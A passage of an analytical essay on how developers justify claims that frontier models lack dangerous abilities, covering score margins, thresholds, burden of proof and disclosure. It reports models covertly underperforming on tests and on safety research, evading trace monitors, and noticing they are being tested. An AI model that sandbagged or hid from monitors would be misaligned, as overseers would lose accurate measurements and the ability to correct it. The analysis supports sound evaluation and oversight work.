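Developers could also measure the overlap between signals instead of guessing it, by running all four on the same set of models with planted abilities and counting the models that get past every one. This would give the combined miss rate without assuming that the signals are independent. To support a combined ratio of 240 with 95% confidence, developers would need to test about 720 models, and at least one signal would have to catch the ability in each. A ratio of 18.5 would require about 55 models. The models would have to hide their abilities in many different ways, however, because testing 55 variations on Cedar would not have prepared developers for Oak.

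## Margins between a test result and the danger threshold

Most inability claims depend at least partly on a score below a pass mark, and the developer has to decide how far below is far enough. The distance it keeps is the margin. It has to cover luck in the choice of questions, ability that the evaluators failed to draw out, and any improvement before the next test. Adding an allowance for each to the score gives a cautious upper estimate:

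upper estimate = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) + e + g

Here p is the model's score, n is the number of questions, e is the allowance for imperfect elicitation and g is the allowance for growth. The square-root term is the sampling error at the usual 95% level.

Suppose a model scores 42% on 200 questions and the danger threshold is 60%. Allowing for sampling error adds 6.8 points, which gives an upper bound of 48.8%. If the evaluators then add 10 points for better elicitation and 5 for growth in the model's ability, the total is 63.8%, which is too high to support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

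This sum assumes that everything goes wrong at once. The evaluators might instead expect to have missed 6 points through poor elicitation, give or take 4, and expect growth of 3 points, give or take 2. If the errors are independent, they can add the expected amounts and combine the uncertainties as a root sum of squares. The estimate is then about 59%, just under the pass mark. But the errors may well be connected, since a rushed team is likely to write fewer questions and elicit badly.

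### Estimating each allowance

Sampling error is the easiest to estimate and to reduce. In the example, increasing the number of questions from 200 to about 1,040 would bring the total below 60% with no other change. Asking the same 200 questions again wouldn't have the same effect, and related questions reduce the error less than unrelated ones. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 156 questions about 52 laboratory procedures, three for each. If a model that understands a procedure tends to get all three right, the sampling error on Astra's score could be anywhere from 8 to 14 points. The pass mark is uncertain too, because OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so a few people's results largely determine it.

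The elicitation allowance is much harder to estimate. A developer can compare the scores it measured for its older models before release with the best scores anyone achieved later. It can also extrapolate the curve of score against effort. In the earlier example, the best score was 34% and the curve was levelling off near 36%, so more of the same method would add about 2 points. The rest of the allowance has to cover methods that nobody has tried, which can have large effects. For example, a string of counting numbers raised Astra's score on mathematics without written reasoning by as much as 13 points, more than the whole allowance in the example.

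Astra's hacking results suggest that two tests of the same model can differ enough to change its rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, and after 41 hours it had a working attack on the current release of a widely used browser. The targets differed, which may explain part of the difference in results, but a developer with only Irregular's result might have rated Astra below Critical.

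The elicitation allowance should be larger when the trace is unreadable, and the earlier monitoring figures give some idea of how much larger. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging by 16 points, roughly what Astra lost when OpenAI told it to underperform. Suppose also that a trace monitor with no false alarms has flagged nothing. If the monitor catches 99% of sandbagging, about its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance falls to 0.1%, and an allowance meant to be large enough 95% of the time doesn't need to cover it. If the monitor catches 11%, roughly its highest rate when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the chance is still 9%, so the allowance has to include all 16 points.

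In the example, the allowance e then rises from 10 to 26 points. A model could pass with a score of up to 38% if its trace is readable, but only up to 23% if it isn't. The 16-point increase comes from one instruction on one test, so a model might hold back by more than that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, concludes from the monitoring results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its trace. Fine-tuning on the test tasks could bring the allowance back down if the developer has measured its miss rate.

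The allowance for growth depends on how fast scores are rising and how long the developer waits before testing again. If scores rise 10 points a year, the allowance should be 5 points for a six-month gap and 2.5 points for a three-month gap. But scores rarely rise steadily. On an S-shaped curve like the one in the scaling example, a model family that has just gained 19 points can gain 34 from the next step of the same size.

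Abilities also improve at different rates in different subjects. Sol solved one of 22 hacking challenges and the next model, Astra, solved ten, a rise of 41 percentage points. On two of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, Astra scored almost the same as Sol. A margin that allows for the same growth in every dangerous ability would be far too small for some abilities and needlessly large for others.

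### Astra's biology scores

For its High-level biology tests, OpenAI reports Astra's ordinary score and a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test for High | Questions | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting with images | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
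| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The correction changes the outcome only on the tacit-knowledge test. The percentages imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and declined 16. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to know the answers to 10 of those 16. That seems likely, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, corrects for refusals by leaving out the refused questions. That method would give 86%, also above the threshold, but it assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

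OpenAI's correction is the more cautious of the two, but it becomes less informative as refusals increase, and a model that refused every question would score 100%.

Astra stayed below the threshold on the test of published procedures even after the correction. But with 108 questions, the sampling error is about 9.4 points, which puts the upper bound at 54.8%, just over the threshold. This did not affect the rating, because Astra had exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High.

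The margin matters more at the Critical level, where OpenAI concludes that Astra lacks the ability. Because models often refuse work in this area, OpenAI also ran a version trained not to refuse. The table gives the best result from any version of Astra.

| How OpenAI scores the test for Critical | Best Astra result | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Variance explained (R²) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
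| Composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, but the margins varied widely. The rank-correlation test has 1,100 cases, and a rough 95% upper bound on Astra's result is 0.57, which leaves a margin of only 0.03 to cover both imperfect elicitation and growth. Sol had scored 0.529, so there is at least no sign of growth on this test. The margin on the R² test is larger, but Sol had scored 0.30 on it, and two more gains the size of the one from Sol to Astra would bring a model to the threshold.

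The thresholds are also uncertain. OpenAI found them difficult to set, drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them, and expects to revise them. It argues that the R² task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited ability at open-ended design, which is harder. If that is right, the threshold includes some extra margin.

Even a large margin can't make up for a test that measures the wrong thing. Astra scored 11.27% against a threshold of 90% on one of the tests that OpenAI has retired, partly because that test graded answers against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results.

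The four tests also cover only design. If design is a step nobody can skip, failing at it is enough to support the claim, however good the model is at everything else. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's full definition of Critical, which a model can also meet by carrying out the whole process for an already regulated threat without human help. That might require very little new design, so low scores on these tests are weaker evidence that a model lacks this ability.

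### Refusal and covert underperformance

OpenAI corrects for open refusals, which it finds with probes, but not for covert underperformance. The version trained not to refuse scored slightly better than the ordinary model on two of the Critical tests and slightly worse on the R² test, which suggests that refusals were not the main reason for the low scores. Both versions could still have been covertly underperforming.

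Taking the best result from several versions helps a little more, because if one version underperformed less than another, the higher score would count. But the versions share most of their training and may well share a tendency to underperform. OpenAI names prompting and scaffolding among the elicitation methods it used, and lists fine-tuning as something that could bring out more ability. Fine-tuning on the test tasks would have been a better check for underperformance.

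OpenAI's sandbagging experiment allows a crude estimate of how much deliberate underperformance could change the biology results. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra kept about 81% of its usual score. If the biology results were low by the same proportion, the true rank correlation would be 0.65, above the threshold of 0.600. The R² and composite scores would rise to 0.49 and 0.55 but remain below their thresholds. The claim that Astra is below Critical would then depend on how many of the tests a model has to pass.

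There is no evidence that Astra did this on the biology tests. Sol's nearly identical rank correlation is some evidence against it, because Sol was much worse at hiding instructed sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores add little evidence, since both models could have been holding back by the same amount.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Separating these problems from refusals is a good idea because refusals need a different correction.

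### Why OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement

OpenAI also concluded that Astra did not reach High in AI self-improvement, but the margin seems to have been thinner than in biology. The result that OpenAI's discussion compares with a threshold comes from a test built on 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra fixed 32 of them, or 78.05%. OpenAI describes this score as below its indicative threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold's value there. With so few tasks, the 95% upper bound on the score is about 90%, so any threshold below that would be within sampling error.

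The test also includes six tasks that require the model to find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments. OpenAI later found Astra quietly underperforming on this kind of work, safety research. If the six are among the 41 and Astra failed all of them for this reason, it would have scored 93% without the underperformance. That is an extreme case, but counting refusals would not have corrected for any quiet underperformance.

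On the other tests in this category, OpenAI mostly reports progress. Astra did well at writing efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware and beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI correctly points out that training a small model doesn't show that Astra could design and carry out a frontier-scale training run, but this isn't evidence that it couldn't. To support a claim that Astra lacks the ability, OpenAI needs a task that Astra fails and that any model with the ability could do.

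The time limit and scoring may also understate what Astra can do. In a test of whether it could improve other models through post-training, OpenAI allowed five hours instead of the original benchmark's ten. An AI judge gave a zero to any run it classified as cheating. That is fair for measuring honest work, but a model that cheated might still have been able to do the task honestly.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in this category less than three months after publishing the Astra results, so any margin Astra had was too small to cover one new release.

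### Alert thresholds and test intervals

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and adds an earlier alert threshold for each. The alert threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google calls the distance between the two thresholds a safety buffer, and may test more often or change the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small.

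Google does a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. The lighter tests that help Google decide this need their own margin, because a model that hides an improvement on them may never get the full assessment.

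The framework also handles elicitation sensibly. Google accepts that outsiders may work harder than its own evaluators to bring out a dangerous ability, so it makes its tests conservative. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into eliciting that ability than it does. It may therefore use its own experience of speeding up research with AI as evidence. This could justify a smaller margin, provided the model is really trying when it does Google's research.

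Anthropic's original policy set a numerical margin, a "6x scaling buffer", expressed as an increase in scale rather than in points on a test. In a 2024 review still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because existing techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence.

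The review also shows that reducing one allowance can increase another. Anthropic had been testing every three months and completed one round three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. Some of the tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the worked example, this would add 2.5 points to the growth allowance, so it would be worthwhile only if the extra time reduced the elicitation allowance by more than that.

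Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, the month it rewrote the policy, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

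The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not specify in detail which tests Anthropic will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company instead promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It will also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

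Google has a buffer but no fixed calendar. Anthropic has committed to a reporting calendar without fixing a buffer, so both policies leave much to the company's judgement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for this and notes that outsiders have little power to hold it to account. Of the twelve such policies that METR compared in December 2025, only nine dealt with when or how often to test, and only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full ability.

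### If every model sets off the alarm

Wide margins can flag nearly every frontier model, which makes the warning much less useful. Google's recent models suggest that this is a real problem. Google's model cards, as reproduced on the site ConductAtlas, show that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, although Google judged that 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's October finding that it "cannot rule out" that the newest model is approaching thresholds in hacking, biology and the ability to evade oversight. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, earlier models also exceeded the threshold once OpenAI had counted their refusals as correct.

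A pass is still informative when the margin is wide. Suppose a test flags 99% of models that have a dangerous ability and 90% of those that lack it. A flag is about equally likely from either kind of model, so it is weak evidence of the ability. A pass is ten times as likely from a model that lacks the ability, but only one in ten such models passes.

Better evidence can allow more harmless models to pass without also passing a larger share of dangerous ones. If it let the developer narrow the margin until the test flagged 40% of harmless models and still flagged 99% of dangerous ones, 60% of harmless models would pass, compared with 1% of dangerous ones, giving a pass a likelihood ratio of 60. Lowering the allowances without better evidence would also produce more passes, but a larger share of dangerous models would be among them.

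The same distinction applies to what a company does after an alert. Google examines the model more closely and may change the alert threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the closer look has produced new evidence, such as a failure on a harder and more realistic task. Changing the threshold only because the alert keeps going off shrinks the buffer without any new evidence to justify it. Zvi observes that all three leading developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement, which works only if the people in charge take safety seriously.

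Better evidence could shrink the margin needed for the model that scored 42%. With 800 questions instead of 200, the sampling error falls to 3.4 points. Suppose thorough fine-tuning justifies cutting the elicitation allowance to 5 points, and testing every three months cuts the growth allowance to 2.5. The score plus the margin is then 52.9%, about 7 points below the 60% threshold, so the model passes. But if the evaluators still can't rule out 16 points of sandbagging, the total rises to 68.9%, and no number of extra questions would bring it below 60%.

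## Who has to prove the claim, and to whom

When a model's score is below the danger threshold but the score plus the margin is above it, the developer has shown neither that the model has the ability nor that it lacks it. The next step depends on the default, which is the position that holds until someone proves otherwise. A developer with a permissive default treats the model as safe until a test shows the ability, while one with a precautionary default treats it as dangerous until the evidence rules the ability out.

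| Evidence | Permissive default | Precautionary default |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the ability | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| Inconclusive | Existing safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
| Rules the ability out | Existing safeguards | Existing safeguards |

The defaults differ only in the middle row, where results are inconclusive, but that row covers a wider range of scores as traces become harder to read. In the earlier example with a 60% threshold, a model with a readable trace could pass with a score of up to 38%, and a model without one only up to 23%. If a score of 60% or more counts as showing the ability, the inconclusive range is 22 points wide with a readable trace and 37 points wide without one.

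The default also determines who has to produce the evidence. Under a permissive default, somebody has to demonstrate the danger, and outsiders who suspect it rarely have the access to do so. A precautionary default requires the developer, which has the weights, the training records and the money, to show that the model lacks the ability. The main argument against a precautionary default is that nobody can fully prove a negative, so applying it strictly would impose the strongest safeguards on every capable model, including the harmless ones.

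### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic followed a precautionary default when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached this threshold, but activated the safeguards because it "could not rule out" that the model needed them.

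Claude Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers was more concerning. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. These findings did not show that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but they made it harder to argue, as Anthropic had for Sonnet 3.7, that the model was far enough below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

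Caution imposed a fairly small burden on Anthropic and its users in this case. After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards for its next leading model whether or not that model needed them. The main addition for users was a set of classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic could also reverse the decision, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for a threshold at which the only adequate safeguard is to withhold the model.

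Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and concluded that the model did not. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not done so publicly. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision, under which the levels describe sets of safeguards.

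A developer can find that a model lacks an ability without having specified the safeguards that the ability would require. But a developer that hasn't prepared those safeguards has a stronger motive to find them unnecessary, and outsiders can't tell what it would have had to do if it had found the ability.

### How OpenAI words it

OpenAI has a precautionary rule much like Anthropic's in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties and overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

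OpenAI's definition of its highest risk tier for loss of control includes the same rule. The tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts at most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" the model's evasion of human control. Inconclusive monitoring is therefore one of the criteria for this tier. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

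In biology, OpenAI applied the precautionary rule to GPT-6 Astra for the High level but not for Critical. Astra exceeded the pass marks on three of the four tests for High, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people might change that conclusion. OpenAI reasoned that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical because it had crossed none of the four pass marks for that level. It did not ask, as it had for High, whether it could rule the ability out. The answer would have been doubtful on the rank-correlation test, where sampling error left a margin of only 0.03.

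OpenAI's view of its tests helps explain the difference. Its framework describes some tests as able to help rule out an ability but not to establish it. A high score on such a test is inconclusive and leads to precaution or further study, while a low score can be enough to rule the ability out. This is sensible if low scores are trustworthy, but if a model can underperform without anyone noticing, low scores need further study.

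### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Anthropic's second biology threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", on the grounds that the model could not functionally replace rare experts.

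Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion later that month, partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Any error in the Mythos 5.1 finding, which Anthropic had already called uncertain, would therefore also affect the finding for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic then concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Its test results, which thezvi quotes, show that the model helped a great deal. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the reports scored low for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 still cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas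 were.

These weaknesses are relevant because a team that needs a model to replace its missing expert may not notice bad advice. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that most of Anthropic's case for the previous model depended on the same sort of failure, in sessions where people asked it for strategic judgement, original ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such failures are hard to interpret, because a model that was holding back could give poor advice, but so could a capable model with poor tools, and the teams did report operational problems.

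In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule the ability out. In 2026, it concluded from the evidence that the ability was probably absent and reported its uncertainty. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2 but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without an answer, outsiders can't judge whether the company has met its burden of proof, because they don't know how much evidence is enough. A series of modest improvements could also move a model past the threshold without any single one looking significant.

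The change is easier to see in AI research. The Opus 5.5 card reports that internal measures "do not show" that AI has brought a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development. METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times for November, and thezvi notes that it could be as high as 3. The estimate concerns a more advanced internal model than Mythos 5.2, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. If the relevant line is a doubling, METR's range does not rule out that it was crossed, and Anthropic would have treated it as crossed under the rule it applied to Opus 4.

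Anthropic has nonetheless been more cautious in its biology safeguards than in its findings. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Some of these requests come from legitimate researchers, so caution has a larger downside than it did in 2025.

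*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* uses the Fable 5 case to argue that companies already make many of their decisions in the grey area below a threshold. It proposes warning levels between CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and CB-2, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. An inconclusive result would then have a consequence known in advance. The developer would still have to show that its model was below the next warning level, and low scores would be open to the same doubts.

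Blocking queries is also only part of the protection that a threshold is meant to trigger. ASL-3 included measures against theft of the model's weights, and a thief could run the model without the classifiers. A developer that blocks requests as a precaution still has to decide whether to improve its security as a precaution too.

### Who raises a doubt and who answers it

In a safety case, the burden of proof moves back and forth. The developer makes a claim, a challenger raises a defeater, and the developer has to answer it. An exchange over the sandbagging defeater from the template by Goemans and colleagues might go like this.

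1. The developer claims that the model cannot do the proxy tasks, citing its low scores.
2. A challenger objects that the model may have underperformed on purpose.
3. The developer replies that it fine-tuned the model and the scores stayed low.
4. The challenger points out that the training examples came from a different subject, as they did when the blue team cleared Oak in the auditing game.
5. The developer trains the model on the right subject, or else narrows or withdraws the claim.

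A reasonable standard for the objection in step 2 is that the challenger has to show that the problem is realistic for this kind of model. The developer then has to show that it did not affect the result. A bare possibility should not be enough, because any model might be hiding something and every inability claim would fail. But if the challenger had to prove that the model was sandbagging, the objection would almost never succeed against a model with an unreadable trace.

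OpenAI's experiments meet that standard for Astra. They show that, when told to, Astra can underperform without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes underperforms on safety research without being told to. OpenAI should therefore have to address the possibility that Astra underperformed on the biology tests, even though nobody has shown that it did. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues answered this concern partly by arguing that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, but that argument no longer works.

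Barrett and colleagues think developers have blind spots about their own systems and should not be the only ones looking for defeaters. They recommend challengers inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the argument. They also provide a checklist of defeaters for inability arguments about cyberattacks. A checklist helps because the developer has to address every doubt on it, even those that no critic has the access or imagination to raise.

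Developers cannot investigate every defeater at once, so Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking them by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove valid and how much work it would take to resolve. Sandbagging should rank high for its effect on confidence, since a shared cause accounted for nearly all the remaining doubt in the four-signal example. It is also among the defeaters that take the most work to resolve, which could tempt a developer to start with an easier one.

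The effect of an unanswered defeater depends on which part of the argument it undermines. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, and the case must cover both. If the developer can't show that it would notice a novel attack in time, the overall claim fails, however badly the model does at hacking puzzles. They also include a claim that the list of major risks is complete, and expect developers to rely on outside assessments, including from governments, to support it. A flaw in one of several independent lines of evidence does less damage because the others still support the claim, but sandbagging can undermine all of them at once.

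Someone also has to decide whether an answer is good enough. The first claim in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists reasons its own case could be wrong, including that these capabilities may be stronger, and that its models may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may be a useful critic of many arguments, but Claude is a questionable judge of whether Claude models are hiding something.

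Feakins and colleagues make the more basic criticism that existing safety cases for frontier AI present a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at release. In effect, this is a permissive default, since any problem that nobody has found counts in the developer's favour. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They also fault the template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough, which makes that step harder to challenge.

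The template requires monitoring after release and a procedure for revising the case, but Feakins and colleagues also want the argument to begin before training. They suggest, for example, that before anyone builds an architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning, managers might weigh its risks. A developer that followed this advice would have to explain, when it chose the design, how it would later show that the model lacked a dangerous ability, which is better than raising the question after the evidence has become unreadable.

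### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal burden of proof. A company that signs it must test its models with elicitation at least as good as the state of the art. The elicitation must reduce the risk that the tests miss an ability, including because the model is sandbagging, and must match the effort that likely attackers could make. The company must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin for poor elicitation and for improvement after the test.

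California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its danger thresholds, and to follow that framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

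| | EU code of practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | State of the art, matched to likely attackers | No set standard |
| Margin | Required, but the company chooses its size | Not required |
| Acceptance | The company sets and justifies its own criteria, and may proceed only if it meets them | The company describes its own thresholds and must follow its published framework |

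Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state law sets a minimum standard for the company's plan. A developer could apparently adopt a permissive default, state it in its framework and comply with the law by following that framework. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability would probably fall under the exception even if it later proved wrong.

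The European code is stricter, but it also has gaps. It binds only the companies that sign it, although the others still have to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. "State of the art" is also a relative standard. If the best available methods can't reliably detect sandbagging, a company can meet the requirement by using them and still not know whether its model is sandbagging. The safety margin then has to cover that uncertainty, as the 16-point allowance did in the earlier example, but the code doesn't say how large the margin should be. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy both the code and California's law. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" margins, without giving a figure, and a written justification that includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop being valid.

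The laws also determine who receives the argument. Under the code, it goes to the European AI Office. Constantin notes that Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report on monitorability voluntarily, and that the code turns this reporting into a filing to that office. California and New York require developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions, and to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

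When a company uses a model internally, it may rely on a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability before any outsider has tested the model. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a new risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally. The evidence they list for the report includes tests of covert reasoning.

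### Who can see the evidence

A regulator or outside expert who receives an inability claim can check only what the developer lets them see. The Astra system card is unusually open about how little some of its testers were allowed to see.

| Tester | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with visible reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, for comparison |
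| AISI | Raw reasoning in some tests, and a limited period for testing | Time to test monitorability in long, multi-step tasks, and up to 80% of reasoning summaries in long simulated cyberattacks |
| SecureBio | A version trained not to refuse, and tests with the production filters switched off | Any stated access to the model's internal activations |

Apollo wanted to know whether Astra wrote about being tested more often than its predecessor, Sol. It could not read Sol's reasoning traces, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 instead. The difference it found could have first appeared in Sol or in Astra.

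AISI lacked evidence where an inability claim most needs it. It could measure how much Astra solved without writing and how well it controlled its trace, but not whether Astra used those abilities to evade a monitor during long tasks. It also had early signs that Astra's reasoning became harder to read in the later steps of such tasks. AISI had planned to use the summaries to monitor its cyber tests, so the missing summaries hindered that monitoring and left a gap in the record.

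SecureBio's access was better suited to measuring ability because refusals and filters interfered less. But it does not appear to have been able to fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning is the strongest check on a low score.

Astra's behavior on safety research allows a rough comparison of what outsiders and insiders can find. Before release, AISI found no cases in which Astra sabotaged safety research unprompted, and very few in which it refused to help. By November, OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Astra was quietly doing such work badly. AISI was looking for sabotage in a simulated company, while OpenAI measured underperformance on paired coding tasks, so the results don't contradict each other. But OpenAI's staff had the advantage of using the model every day, which an outside tester with a few days' access lacks.

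More time would not remove every obstacle. AISI, METR and a third group, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Help Net Security reports that this model said it suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also holds all the records from monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and studies of the model's internals, which may be more informative than another week of tests that the model recognises.

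### What developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose five indicators that developers should report for each frontier model. The proposal first appeared as a preprint in July 2026, and the later version adds evidence from Astra's release. The researchers chose the five from 21 candidates, based on how informative each was, how easily outsiders could verify it and how practical it was to report. Each indicator covers one condition that trace monitoring needs, and each helps in judging a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

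| Indicator | What the developer discloses | Use for an inability claim |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Whether hard tasks still require written reasoning |
| Naturalness | A score for how easily people can follow the trace | Whether evaluators can find out why an attempt failed |
| Faithfulness | Scores on tests of whether the trace matches the computation | Whether an honest-looking failure is likely to be honest |
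| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that evades the monitor | The monitor's miss rate |
| Uplift | How much the trace improves on monitoring actions alone | How much evidence disappears with the trace |

The access indicator matters most, because outsiders can't check the other four without the traces. When several indicators worsen at once, Davies and Bearman suggest looking at the earliest condition that has failed. For example, if a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down, a good legibility score for what it does write is not very reassuring.

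To make the detection indicator useful for inability claims, developers should report detection of deliberate underperformance separately from other harmful behaviour, both when the model is instructed to hide it and when it is not. A single figure for all harmful behaviour could hide a low detection rate for underperformance. A monitor with the full record caught every successful attack by Astra on a decoy system, but OpenAI's general-purpose monitor caught only 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging on software tasks when the model was trying to avoid detection. An average of these results would look like moderate performance.

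Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to developers, so that the methods can improve and there is no fixed test to game. This will make figures from different companies hard to compare. OpenAI's and AISI's tests of control over the trace gave very different figures even for the same model.

Reporting all five indicators is feasible in principle. When Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they found that no company reported all five, but each indicator was reported by at least one of them. They hope that publishing the figures would make it embarrassing to let monitorability decline, and would assure each company that its rivals were bearing the same burden. They concede that embarrassment may not be enough. OpenAI's disclosures about Astra drew considerable scrutiny, but it released the model anyway. While disclosure is voluntary, the most candid company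 also risks the most criticism.

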